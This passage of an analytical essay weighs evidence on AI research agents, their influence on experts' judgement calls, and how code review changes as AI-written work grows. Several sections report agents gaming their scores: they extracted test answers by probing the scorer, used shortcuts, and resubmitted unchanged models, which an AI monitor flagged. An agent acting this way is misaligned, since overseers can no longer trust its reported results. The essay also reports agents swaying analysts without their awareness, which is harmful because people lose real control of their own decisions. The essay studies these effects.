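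$$0.64\,d + 0.20\,(1-d).$$

If one in ten of the researcher's steps is a detour, the model wins 24% of the time. It wins more than half the time only if over 68% are detours. Real sessions also contain many steps that are neither clearly good nor clearly bad, and Anthropic gives no figures for those.

The second set tested whether the judge favours AI suggestions regardless of their quality. Evidently it doesn't, or the models would have done much better against strong moves. But the test can't rule out hindsight bias. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the crashes come from a software update and a 30% chance that they come from a faulty machine, and both are equally quick to check. A researcher who checks the update first has chosen well, even if the machine turns out to be the cause. A judge with access to the outcome may still prefer a model's suggestion to check the machine first. If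 the judge scored every step by how it turned out, it would prefer the models' suggestions at detours and the researcher's choices at strong moves, which is roughly the pattern Anthropic found. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so we don't know what detours they might have caused.

A researcher also can't tell in advance whether her own plan is a detour or a strong move. If she always followed Mythos Preview's suggestions, she would avoid some detours but give up many strong moves. To benefit from the suggestions, she has to recognise when her own plan is weak, which is part of research taste.

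### Nine agents and two researchers

A project consists of many such steps, and an experiment from April 2026 let agents choose all of them within a problem that people had set. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, studied how to train a strong AI model using only the answers of a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure was the share of a performance gap that a method closes:

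$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{strong model's score} - \text{weak model's score}}{\text{strong model's score if trained on correct answers} - \text{weak model's score}}.$$

For example, if the weak model scores 60% and the strong model would reach 80% with correct answers, a method that brings the strong model to 70% closes half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best closed 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days and closed 97% of it. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings and code. Their work cost about $18,000 in total.

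The people and the agents worked under different conditions. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in 112 hours, while the agents put in 800. The people adapted published methods, whereas the agents could invent their own and had the people's code to start from. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. In an extreme case, an agent trained many versions of a model, kept the one that happened to score best and used it to train the next generation, so some of the 97% may be due to luck with the test data.

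The agents' success carried over to some new problems. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the experiment, their best method closed 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, where it did twice as well as the people's best method. Their second-best method closed 75% on mathematics but made the coding results worse. Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-scale commercial model, and gained half a point, within the noise. The summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues describe a method that had closed 78% of the original gap. They suspect the cause of the weak result was their own simple way of extracting the model's preferences, and they tried no other method at that scale.

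People made the main planning decisions before the agents started. They deliberately chose a problem with a single objective measure of success, decided how to score it, and gave each agent a different starting direction, such as changing how much weight each piece of training data received. These directions were vague but seem to have mattered a great deal. Nine agents without them soon settled on similar ideas and closed a little under 70% of the gap, almost three times as much as the two researchers had. A few lines of guidance may therefore have added nearly 30 percentage points, although this compares only one team with another. In earlier trials, though, agents did worse with more detailed guidance, in the form of a fixed workflow, than when they could plan their own work.

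People also had to decide which results to believe. On the mathematics problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and chose it without using the weak model. On the coding problems, agents ran the programs to see which worked. Other agents uncovered the correct test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and they disqualified the entries they caught.

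### Twenty-eight researchers with one attempt each

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) compared AI agents with a larger group of 28 researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each researcher had written a paper on at least one of the study's ten problems, which were kinds of misbehaviour by AI models, such as lying under pressure or agreeing with a user's mistakes. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours repeatedly proposing a training method, testing it and reading the score. The researchers submitted 30 ideas across seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each. Chen and colleagues then tested every idea the same way.

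The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues caution against treating this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers never saw scores and couldn't revise their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 methods were all equally good and their scores varied at random with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would overstate that method's quality by about 8 points. Researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and resources, might also have produced stronger ideas.

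Training one method took only about half an hour, so the agents could go through several rounds of feedback before they overtook the best human idea. This is good evidence that a quick search with feedback beats a single careful proposal. To test whose taste was better, Chen and colleagues would have needed to compare the researchers' ideas with the agents' first proposals, or let the researchers revise theirs too. The agents were still cheaper, at about $4 an hour for the AI model's use, excluding the training hardware, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

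A second experiment is more useful for deciding where to spend human time. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. On one problem, Chen and colleagues also gave each of the five agents in a team a different human idea. The extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods, and the teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead, though the difference was within the margin of error.

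This seems to conflict with the April experiment, in which different starting directions helped. The August result is less likely to be a fluke, because that experiment ran each kind of team seven times and April's ran each only once. But the April directions were also vague and kept the agents apart, while the August ideas were specific and the agents could abandon them. The August agents also used a newer model and began by reading a survey of published research, whether or not they received a human idea, so one more idea may have added little.

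Choosing how to measure success made a much larger difference. When a team worked towards a single test of whether a model obeys malicious instructions hidden in a document, its best method closed 71% of the distance to a perfect score. On two similar but unseen tests, the same method closed only 2% of the distance on one and made the model worse on the other (−12%). In the main experiment, the agents had to improve on three to five tests at once, and for all ten problems their best methods also improved results on an unseen test. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine what the agents find.

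### OpenAI's research intern

Experiments with a fixed score leave out much of what happens in a working laboratory. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company's research staff use agents. By its own measurements, OpenAI had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

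People still often help this intern. Over the previous six months, they intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant human steering, especially on complex tasks. It doesn't report what the interventions were, so it's unclear how many required judgement, such as telling an agent that its experiment can't answer the question, and how many were routine, such as supplying a password.

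The figure also covers only tasks that succeeded, so it can't show how much the interventions helped. Suppose 60 of 100 tasks succeed, 33 of them with an intervention. If people also intervened in 10 of the 40 failures, the success rate is 77% with an intervention and 47% without. If they intervened in 30, the rates are 52% and 73%, which makes intervening look harmful. Even those rates would be hard to interpret, because people tend to step in when a task is already going badly.

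OpenAI also sorted the text that its agents produced by type of research work. Very little of it was high-level planning, and people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. But the amount of text is a poor guide to importance, since a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence while the project's code takes thousands of lines. Neither this breakdown nor Anthropic's figures on planning decisions in Claude Code measures whether people or AI would make such choices better. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision by March 2028, and Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions.

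### Whether research taste remains a human advantage

An Anthropic article calls research taste an area of human comparative advantage "for now", but also suggests that models may eventually learn it, as they learned to explain jokes after failing at first.

Outside the AI companies, the economist Benno Torgler takes the first side. In *AI shifts scientific excellence from output to judgement*, he argues that papers and code are becoming abundant while accountable judgement remains scarce. He wants assessments of scientists to give more weight to choosing consequential questions and recognising failure. The essay *Taste Is Not a Moat* takes the second side. Its author used to design software and leave the coding to AI, but increasingly lets the model do both. The essay compares taste to an investor's edge, which is valuable only while others lack it, and predicts that the edge will shrink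 as ordinary AI output improves. Both pieces offer arguments rather than measurements, and the evidence differs for each part of research taste.

The experiments with agents don't test how well AI chooses problems, because people chose the problem every time. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, came closer. Ten AI safety researchers rated 135 research proposals written by an AI model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The study then selected 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident that one proposal was clearly better. Ratings by researchers who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5, the best of the AI models tested, did so 60% of the time, and no other model was clearly better than guessing.

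That is the best evidence that people still have an advantage in this part of the work, but it's weaker than the 17-point gap suggests. The 77% applies only to pairs selected for being clear. When Baig and colleagues counted ratings at every level of confidence, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before the discussions, about what guessing would give. The models had no discussion partner. Since nobody carried out the proposals, the test shows whether models share experts' preferences, but not whether those preferences lead to better research.

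The results don't show a steady decline in the human advantage either. Several models released after Fable 5, including Anthropic's Opus 5, scored no better than chance. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning effort to 60% at its highest, so part of the gap may reflect how models are used.

People have helped judge which results to trust. They caught the agents' tricks in April, and in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* experts rejected papers that agents had written. These cases don't show that human checking is reliable. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that automated research could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor agents notice. Experts may also adopt an agent's preferences as their own, in which case their approval adds little. Models are also taking over some of the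 checking. In the August study, an AI monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, though it may have missed others. Most were flagged because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score.

The case that humans' advantage is shrinking is strongest for deciding when to drop an approach. A better sense of direction would have saved time in the 129 detours, and newer models did better on them. Wen and colleagues also report that their agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Someone who shared the researchers' taste and could veto ideas would have stopped that work.

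Wen and colleagues raise the more radical possibility that good results depend more on a wide variety of ideas than on taste. Whether that holds depends on how long each experiment takes. Suppose that one of ten ideas works. Testing them in random order takes 5.5 tests on average, while a researcher with good taste might need 2. If a test takes half an hour, her taste saves less than two hours. If it takes a month, her taste saves three and a half months. Anthropic's experiments used small models and short training runs, where taste saves the least time. Chen and colleagues expect that some serious failures will appear only in agents that work for days, and testing remedies for those failures will take much longer.

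Trying everything also requires a score that shows which idea works. If the score is misleading, more attempts mostly create more chances to find something that only looks good, as the agents with a single test did. Anthropic therefore expects the main difficulty in this research to shift from having ideas to evaluating them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) likewise calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question agents raise for science funders and policymakers. If they are right, judging results will be the most important part of taste, and the evidence that humans have a lasting advantage in it is still thin.

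Human choices can remain as valuable even as their advantage over the model's choices shrinks, because each choice now directs more work. Suppose a researcher's choice of direction makes ten days of agent work 10% more productive than the model's own choice would, which adds the equivalent of one day. If her advantage falls to 5% while the work she directs grows to 40 days, she adds two days. Her contribution falls only when her advantage shrinks faster than the work she directs grows, and it disappears once the model chooses as well as she does.

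## Judgement calls: a trial with 50 analysts

A person who directs an agent's work adds something only if her choices are really her own. Many of these choices are judgement calls, where the evidence supports more than one option, and an agent can argue for one before the person has thought about any of them. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how far such arguments sway experts. Fifty professional analysts evaluated a policy with Claude Code. For each judgement call, a coin flip secretly decided which option the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time.

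Joren and Tamkin work at Anthropic and Herdağdelen was in its fellowship programme, so this is again a company studying its own product. Bias towards the product is less of a worry than usual, though, because the result is hardly favourable to it.

### Four decisions about a farm programme

The analysts all had experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate what a programme caused from what would have happened anyway. Each acted as lead analyst for Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised a voluntary advisory service for its members. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or stop it, and had said it needed a productivity gain of about 3 to 4%. The analysts received data on the farms and had to provide an estimate of the gain, a confidence interval and a recommendation.

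To get there, they had to settle four questions that the data could not answer for them. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the two options for each, and the Ukrainian news site OBOZ.UA, in *ШІ непомітно маніпулює нашими рішеннями*, gives the share of analysts who chose the one their agent favoured:

| Decision | Options | Chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
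| How to weight the farms | Equally, or by production | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Levels adjustment, or difference-in-differences | 82% |
| Which farms the result covers | The full membership, or enrolled farms only | 81% |

Levels adjustment compares enrolled farms with the others while allowing for measured differences such as size. It can mislead if better-run farms were more likely to enrol and the data don't show how well a farm is run. Difference-in-differences compares how much each group changed after the programme began, which removes any constant advantage. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the programme. Weighting by production gives large farms more influence over the result, while equal weighting counts the effect on a smallholder just as much. The last choice in the table matters because farms that volunteered may have had the most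 to gain.

A worked example with invented numbers shows how much one of these choices can matter. Suppose that without the advice a farm harvests 5.0 tonnes per hectare and spends $1,000 per hectare, and that with it the farm harvests 5.3 tonnes and spends $1,040. The gain in yield per hectare is

$$\frac{5.3}{5.0} - 1 = 6\%,$$

and the gain in yield per dollar is

$$\frac{5.3/1040}{5.0/1000} - 1 \approx 1.9\%.$$

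Both figures are correct, but only the first meets the board's threshold. An analyst who thinks land is the scarce resource will recommend extending the programme, and one who worries about farmers' costs will recommend stopping it.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and were told to make the best honest case for the option the coin had selected. They could not misrepresent the data, and they had to give up the position if the evidence went against it. A fifth coin flip decided which final recommendation the agent would favour. The analysts did not know about any of this.

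### How much the coin decided

An analyst who ignored the agent completely would still match a coin flip half the time, so the 86% needs some unpacking. Suppose the agent's leaning settles a share $f$ of the decisions and the analyst settles the rest independently. Then

$$f + \frac{1-f}{2} = 0.86, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad f = 0.72.$$

This agrees with the effect that Herdağdelen and colleagues estimated directly. Analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. The coin flip therefore determined nearly three quarters of the decisions. In half of those, on average, the agent argued for what the analyst would have chosen anyway, so it changed the outcome in about 36% of all decisions.

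Some analysts had already expressed a preference before the agent made its case. They switched 60% of the time when the agent favoured the other option and 6% of the time when it agreed with them. The paper reports a difference of 53 points. The comparison matters because people also change their minds for reasons of their own, and the 6% is a rough estimate of how often.

Neither research experience nor education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI reliably reduced the effect, according to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. With only 50 people, however, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference between, for example, junior and senior analysts.

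The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a smaller and much less certain effect. When the agent favoured extending the programme, 54% of analysts recommended that, compared with 36% when it favoured stopping. The main statistical model, which adjusts for some of the participants' characteristics, gives an effect of 17 points with a p-value of 0.069. The Italian technology site TecnoAndroid points out that this p-value comes from a one-sided test, which checks only for an effect in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.14, with a 95% interval from roughly −5 to 40 points. The true effect could be zero, or more than half as large as the effect on the analytical decisions.

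A weaker effect makes sense at this stage because the analysts already had an estimate and a threshold to compare it with, which left less to argue about. Herdağdelen and colleagues also looked at whether the agent could get people to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate. They found a difference of 23 points, but this too could be chance (p = 0.110).

But the agent had already influenced the estimate. In an exploratory analysis, the leanings on the four analytical decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or stop the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. If this result holds up, the agents affected the policy mainly through choices that look technical, and an organisation that reserved only the final recommendation for a person would leave most of that influence in place.

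The 82% deserves some caution because the four leanings can combine in 16 ways, which leaves only about three of the 50 analysts for each combination. Even if the leanings had no effect, a rule that picked the most common recommendation within each combination would be right about 76% of the time in the same data. A simpler rule, such as counting how many leanings tend to raise the estimate, would leave far less room for luck. Repeating the trial with new analysts would show how much of the 82% was luck. The leanings had large effects on the individual decisions, so some of that influence likely carries through to the recommendations.

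### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, most analysts could accurately recall what they had decided. Of those who answered the final questionnaire, 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The agent had influenced them about as much as it had influenced those who said it had played the leading role. The Romanian news agency Mediafax reports in *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* that the analysts who followed the agent most closely were about as confident in their conclusions as the rest. So a manager couldn't have identified the most influenced analysts by asking them how sure they were or whose idea it was.

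When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

These two figures are easy to over-interpret. Difference-in-differences has only a few standard justifications, and an analyst who had never spoken to an agent would probably give one of them. The near-verbatim answers are better evidence of borrowing. People who justify a method also normally give the reason for it without naming the textbook or colleague it came from, so the analysts may have left out the agent's part more from habit than from any wish to hide it.

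Even so, a reader can't tell from the written justifications that the agent chose the option. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. Psychologists knew about this problem with self-reports long before language models. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers showed estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The false prices skewed both groups' valuations equally. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the estate agents, who averaged seven to nine years in the job, largely denied it and pointed to the features of the house and the neighbourhood.

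### Whether following the agent was a mistake

Most research on overreliance on AI uses questions with a right answer. A person who accepts a wrong answer from the AI relies too much, and one who rejects a correct answer relies too little. Neither definition applies in this trial because both options were defensible, so an analyst's choice of yield per hectare can't be called an error.

It's also reasonable to change one's mind after hearing a good argument. The agents' arguments were honest, and an analyst with no strong view can save time for other work by accepting one, as people do with a trusted colleague. There is some evidence that agents' own preferences wouldn't lead her far astray. Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026) describes a paper by Serafin Grundl in which AI agents and economists worked on the same causal questions. Their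 median estimates were similar, and the economists produced more extreme results.

The size of the effect also depends partly on the design. Herdağdelen and colleagues made the leanings strong so that they could measure the influence. An agent in ordinary use may have a weak preference, or mention both options without being asked. And because the cooperative was fictional, the analysts had no history with its farmers and no stake in the result. Someone who had spent years working with those farms might have known at once that operating costs were the owners' main worry. The trial tested general knowledge of methods and left little room for the subject knowledge that seemed to help people in Claude Code sessions.

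This defence is weak because a coin flip decided which option the agent presented. If the analysts had weighed the two options and found one better, they should have chosen it however the coin landed. Instead, they accepted the agent's option in nearly three quarters of the decisions, and would presumably have accepted the other just as readily. Each acceptance may have been reasonable by itself, but together they show that an analyst's agreement was very weak evidence of which option suited Greenfields.

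That matters because organisations put an expert in charge of these decisions to get her judgement. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. Many of these choices would count as the person's in the earlier figures on who makes planning decisions in Claude Code, since she makes the final decision. The analysts in this trial also made the final decision, but they usually repeated the agent's judgement.

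The choice between defensible options can also change the conclusion. In the worked example, choosing between land and cost reversed the recommendation. That choice depends on what the cooperative's members want, which neither the analyst nor the agent could find in the data. The best response might have been to ask the board to clarify. A persuasive agent makes such a question less likely, because the matter already seems settled.

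People's own judgement protects them even less when an adviser promotes a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people made everyday financial and emotional decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Some of the AI advisers were secretly instructed to promote an inferior option. These advisers raised the odds that people preferred that option about five- to eightfold, and between 76% and 87% of participants still called them helpful. The participants weren't making decisions in their own profession, and the advisers didn't have to be honest, so the result doesn't apply directly to the analysts. It does show that users' satisfaction with advice is not evidence that the advice is harmless.

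### Many analysts, one agent

One analyst who adopts an agent's preference on a close call does little harm. The picture changes when many analysts use the same model. Suppose that two analysts would each choose between two options at random if left alone, so that they agree 50% of the time. If both follow a shared leaning 86% of the time, they agree in

$$0.86^2 + 0.14^2 \approx 76\%$$

of cases. For all four decisions together, agreement rises from 6% to about 33%. A policymaker who sees two teams reach the same conclusion by the same method would take this as confirmation, although much of the agreement came from the model. Herdağdelen and colleagues have the same concern about research on AI safety, where a model's preferences could shape studies that are supposed to check models like it.

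This calculation assumes that the model leans the same way every time. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that. When coding agents chose their own methods, OpenAI's Codex varied them as much as human research teams did, and Claude Code varied them considerably more. No agent's analysis matched any of the 342 human analyses on all 174 choices of method. Both agents also produced a spread of results broadly like that of the human teams.

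Agents that vary this much would be less likely to create a false consensus, but variation between runs doesn't restore the analyst's judgement. If the agent argues for yield per hectare on Monday and yield per dollar on Tuesday, and she agrees both times, her method depends on chance, much as it depended on the coin in the trial. Two teams that disagree for this reason learn nothing about the farms from disagreeing.

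### Eleven analysts without an agent

Another 11 analysts did the same evaluation without an agent. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the 50 who used one. Six of the 11 (55%) made serious errors in method or code, compared with 3 of the 50 (6%).

A gap that large is unlikely to be luck, but it doesn't show that Claude Code prevented the errors. The 11 had chosen to work without an agent, and they had less experience on average. Less experienced analysts would probably have been slower and made more mistakes with any tools, and the data don't separate the effect of experience from the effect of the agent.

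The main result doesn't depend on this group, because it compares analysts who all used an agent and were assigned by coin flip. It shows how far an agent's leaning pulls analysts in one direction or the other. But no analysts were randomly assigned to work without an agent, so the trial can't show what the same people would have chosen by themselves.

If agents do reduce serious errors, as seems plausible, giving them up to protect independent judgement could be a bad trade. An analyst who chooses her own weighting and then makes a mistake in the code hasn't helped the cooperative. It would be better to keep the agent for execution and change how it takes part in the judgement calls.

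### Ways to keep the choice with the person

Herdağdelen and colleagues propose that agents present the case for both options, or ask for the expert's view before offering their own. They also recommend that organisations choose in advance which decisions need a person's independent assessment. The trial didn't test any of these measures, but some of its results suggest how well they might work.

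The trial offers some support for asking for the expert's view first. Analysts who had already expressed a preference seemed less swayed by the agent, though they still ended up with its option 60% of the time when it disagreed with them. When it agreed, the figure was 94%. If the two cases were equally common, they followed the agent about 77% of the time, compared with 86% over all decisions. By the earlier formula, the agent's leaning settled 54% of their decisions instead of 72%.

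That comparison may overstate the remedy's benefit. Analysts who volunteered a preference probably had stronger views than those who didn't, so a rule that makes everybody state one would collect many half-formed opinions that analysts would abandon at the first counterargument. Asking for a reason along with the choice might work better. An analyst who writes "members judge us by their costs" gives the agent something specific to answer and leaves a record that somebody can compare with the final report.

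Presenting both cases addresses the problem more directly, since the analysts heard a strong argument for only one side. But the agent still writes both arguments. If it prefers one side, it could argue that side more vividly, and the analyst might still believe she had compared the two fairly. Researchers could test this by repeating the coin flips with agents that must argue both sides and measuring how much the 72-point effect falls.

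The level at which a person reviews the work also matters. Anthropic says that users most want to judge the overall strategy, which they can review in advance with Claude Code's Plan Mode. Choices like the four in the trial belong in such a plan, but a plan normally gives one option for each choice, with the reasons for it, so a reviewer sees roughly what the analysts saw.

Turner suggests telling the agent, in a file of standing instructions, to flag each judgement call and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. He also wants to be able to say how the conclusions would change under the alternatives before he puts his name to an analysis. Agents make that much easier. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* observes that human teams usually lack the resources to run 50 versions of an analysis in parallel, but agents can do it.

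For Greenfields, the agent could run all 16 combinations of the four choices. If every estimate came out above 4%, the board could extend the programme without settling the arguments about method. If the estimates fell on both sides of 4%, depending mostly on whether productivity meant yield per hectare or per dollar, the analyst would know which question to take to the board. She should write down her preferences before seeing the 16 results, or she may choose the method that gives the answer she hoped for.

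Giving people a stronger reason to be careful may achieve little. TecnoAndroid describes a study from July 2026 by Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro, with 3,132 participants in five experiments. People answered difficult questions and could always say that they didn't know. Those who received deliberately wrong suggestions from an AI said "I don't know" far less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of the level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Payments for right answers and penalties for wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. Those incentives could reward people for resisting a bad suggestion because the questions had right answers. An employer can't offer the same reward for a judgement call, which has no answer key.

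An employer can still measure deference as the trial did. A company could give its analysts a practice case with agents that lean in randomly chosen directions, and see how often the analysts' recommendations match the agents' lean. It would learn little about any one person from a handful of decisions, but it would find out whether its analysts are making the choices it relies on them to make in its own kind of work.

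## Reviewing finished work

By the time a report reaches a reviewer, the analyst and the agent have made the judgement calls, and the text usually shows only the options they chose. Routine review can catch departures from criteria stated in advance, such as a wrong total or a claim without a source, but it tends to miss problems the criteria don't cover.

### A report that passes every check

Suppose the agent in the sales investigation reports that sales fell from $10.0 million to $8.8 million, with pumps accounting for $0.8 million of the fall, valves for $0.3 million and spare parts for $0.1 million. It notes that pump prices rose at the start of the quarter and recommends cutting them by 5%. The report passes every check on the manager's list: the total matches the accounts, the parts add up to the whole fall, and she can rerun every query and get the same figure.

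But she wanted to know why customers bought less, and the report only shows which products sold less. If the agent had sorted the same orders by customer, it would have found that $0.9 million of the fall came from the two customers that merged in February. They are using up their combined stock and will order again when it runs out, whatever the price. If the company still sells $4 million of pumps a quarter, the price cut costs it about $200,000 a quarter and does nothing about most of the fall.

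Every figure in the report is right, but the agent assumed that the price rise caused the fall because it came before it, and never tried breaking the figures down by customer. Once somebody has thought of that breakdown, the manager can add it to her checklist, and next quarter's review will catch the omission.

### Twice the load for each reviewer

The best data on review at scale come from software companies. A developer proposes a change to the code, called a pull request, and a colleague normally reviews it before the company merges it into the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company supplied the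 data but took no part in the analysis.

Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI accounts for only part of this increase. The main estimate of its effect, which removes changes that affected everyone in the same month, is a gain of about 1.5 times. Because the company also had more active developers, total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of people reviewing code grew by a factor of only 1.5. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as much to review.

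The company coped mainly by giving more of the review to AI:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |

People were probably doing more reviewing, although these percentages make it look like less. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If the percentages start from the same period, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

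The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that each reviewer had a fairly fixed amount of time for detailed comments. The doubling doesn't prove that people stopped reading, because a reviewer can read carefully, find nothing, and approve without comment.

Review also got slower. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. Those the company had labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge and drew about 9% more human comments, but they didn't need more rounds of revision. Among pull requests with written human comments, the slowest tenth used to take at least 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Waiting times for all pull requests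 recovered sooner because fewer went through detailed human review.

This company had new code, generous budgets for AI and a public target, so other companies may see smaller gains. But reviewers elsewhere describe the same pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 people, 78% said they have had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged open-source pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

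However, AI authorship may not directly cause limited review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people in open-source AI projects typically reviewed AI-written pull requests about 8 percentage points less often than other pull requests. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people accounted for much of it.

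### What flat revert rates can show

Despite this, the usual signs of trouble at He and colleagues' company changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly.

The merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because careless reviewers also merge most of what they see. The revert rate is better evidence, because reverts should have become more common if thinner review had let through many faults that people soon noticed. He and colleagues reasonably conclude that quality did not drop suddenly.

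A flat revert rate can't show that review works as well as before, because the rate also depends on how many changes were faulty before review. Suppose that 10 of every 100 changes used to be faulty and reviewers caught 60% of them, so 4 got through. If AI tools then halve the number of faulty changes to 5 but reviewers catch only 20%, 4 still get through. The revert rate stays the same, although review is only a third as effective. The rate would also stay flat if AI reviewers had fully made up for the loss of human review, or if human review had never caught much.

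Developers may also be more likely now to fix a faulty change than to undo it, since AI can write a fix in minutes. At the usage levels of April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether these fixed old bugs or new ones. After allowing for developers being busier overall, they found no sign that developers had to repair their own AI-written code soon after merging it. That check covered only fixes made by the same developer within two weeks, so it would miss a fault that a colleague repaired a month later.

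Reverts and fixes also miss the kind of error in the sales report. If a feature works perfectly but no customer wanted it, nobody has a reason to undo it.

Anthropic's October 2026 study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, had a similar result. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*, the study found no difference between human and agent code on several measures of later correction or deletion, but acknowledged that these measures don't cover every aspect of quality. Code changes per engineer had meanwhile risen about fivefold in six months.

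### Agents that wait for people

The same study is the source of the widely repeated figure that agents spend 80% of session time waiting for a person. In it, Nathan Wilmers, Regina Catipon, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory combined usage records with surveys, calendars and 17 interviews.

Press accounts disagree about what the 80% measures. Diario TI describes it as the share of time in interactive sessions that agents spent waiting for new instructions. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, describes it as the share of session delays that came from waiting for human input. That would be a much weaker finding, because if delays took up a tenth of a session, waiting for people would take up only 8% of it. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, says the agents spend more time waiting for people than working,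 which fits the first description better.

The figure also depends on how the researchers treated long breaks. They left out waits of more than 30 minutes when they counted agents' working hours, but Diario TI mentions this rule only for that count. Suppose an agent works for an hour, waits a total of an hour for quick replies, and then waits three more hours while its user is in meetings. It has waited for 80% of the session if those three hours count and 50% if they don't.

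Even if the 80% figure were correct, it wouldn't show that human attention limits the work. Suppose agents work for 10 minutes at a time and then need an answer that takes a person 10 minutes to give. Someone with five such agents is busy all day, and each agent works for 10 minutes out of every 50, so it waits 80% of the time. Now suppose someone has a single agent, goes to lunch when it stops, and answers it 40 minutes later. That agent also waits 80% of the time, but its user had plenty of attention to spare. In other sessions, the agent may have finished its work.

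Hochstein, a software engineer who writes about complex systems, points out that the study doesn't cover whether idle agents matter to the business. An idle agent matters little unless somebody needs its result. Anthropic could test whether attention is the limit by giving some teams more time to answer their agents and seeing whether they complete more useful work.

The study's estimate of reading time is stronger evidence that people can't review everything. The researchers converted each department's weekly agent output into words and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Reading one person's weekly agent output would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

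People don't need to read all of an agent's output, since much of it is likely to be code or notes on intermediate steps. But choosing what to read is hard because, according to one engineer, agents ask for help with trivial problems as urgently as with serious ones.

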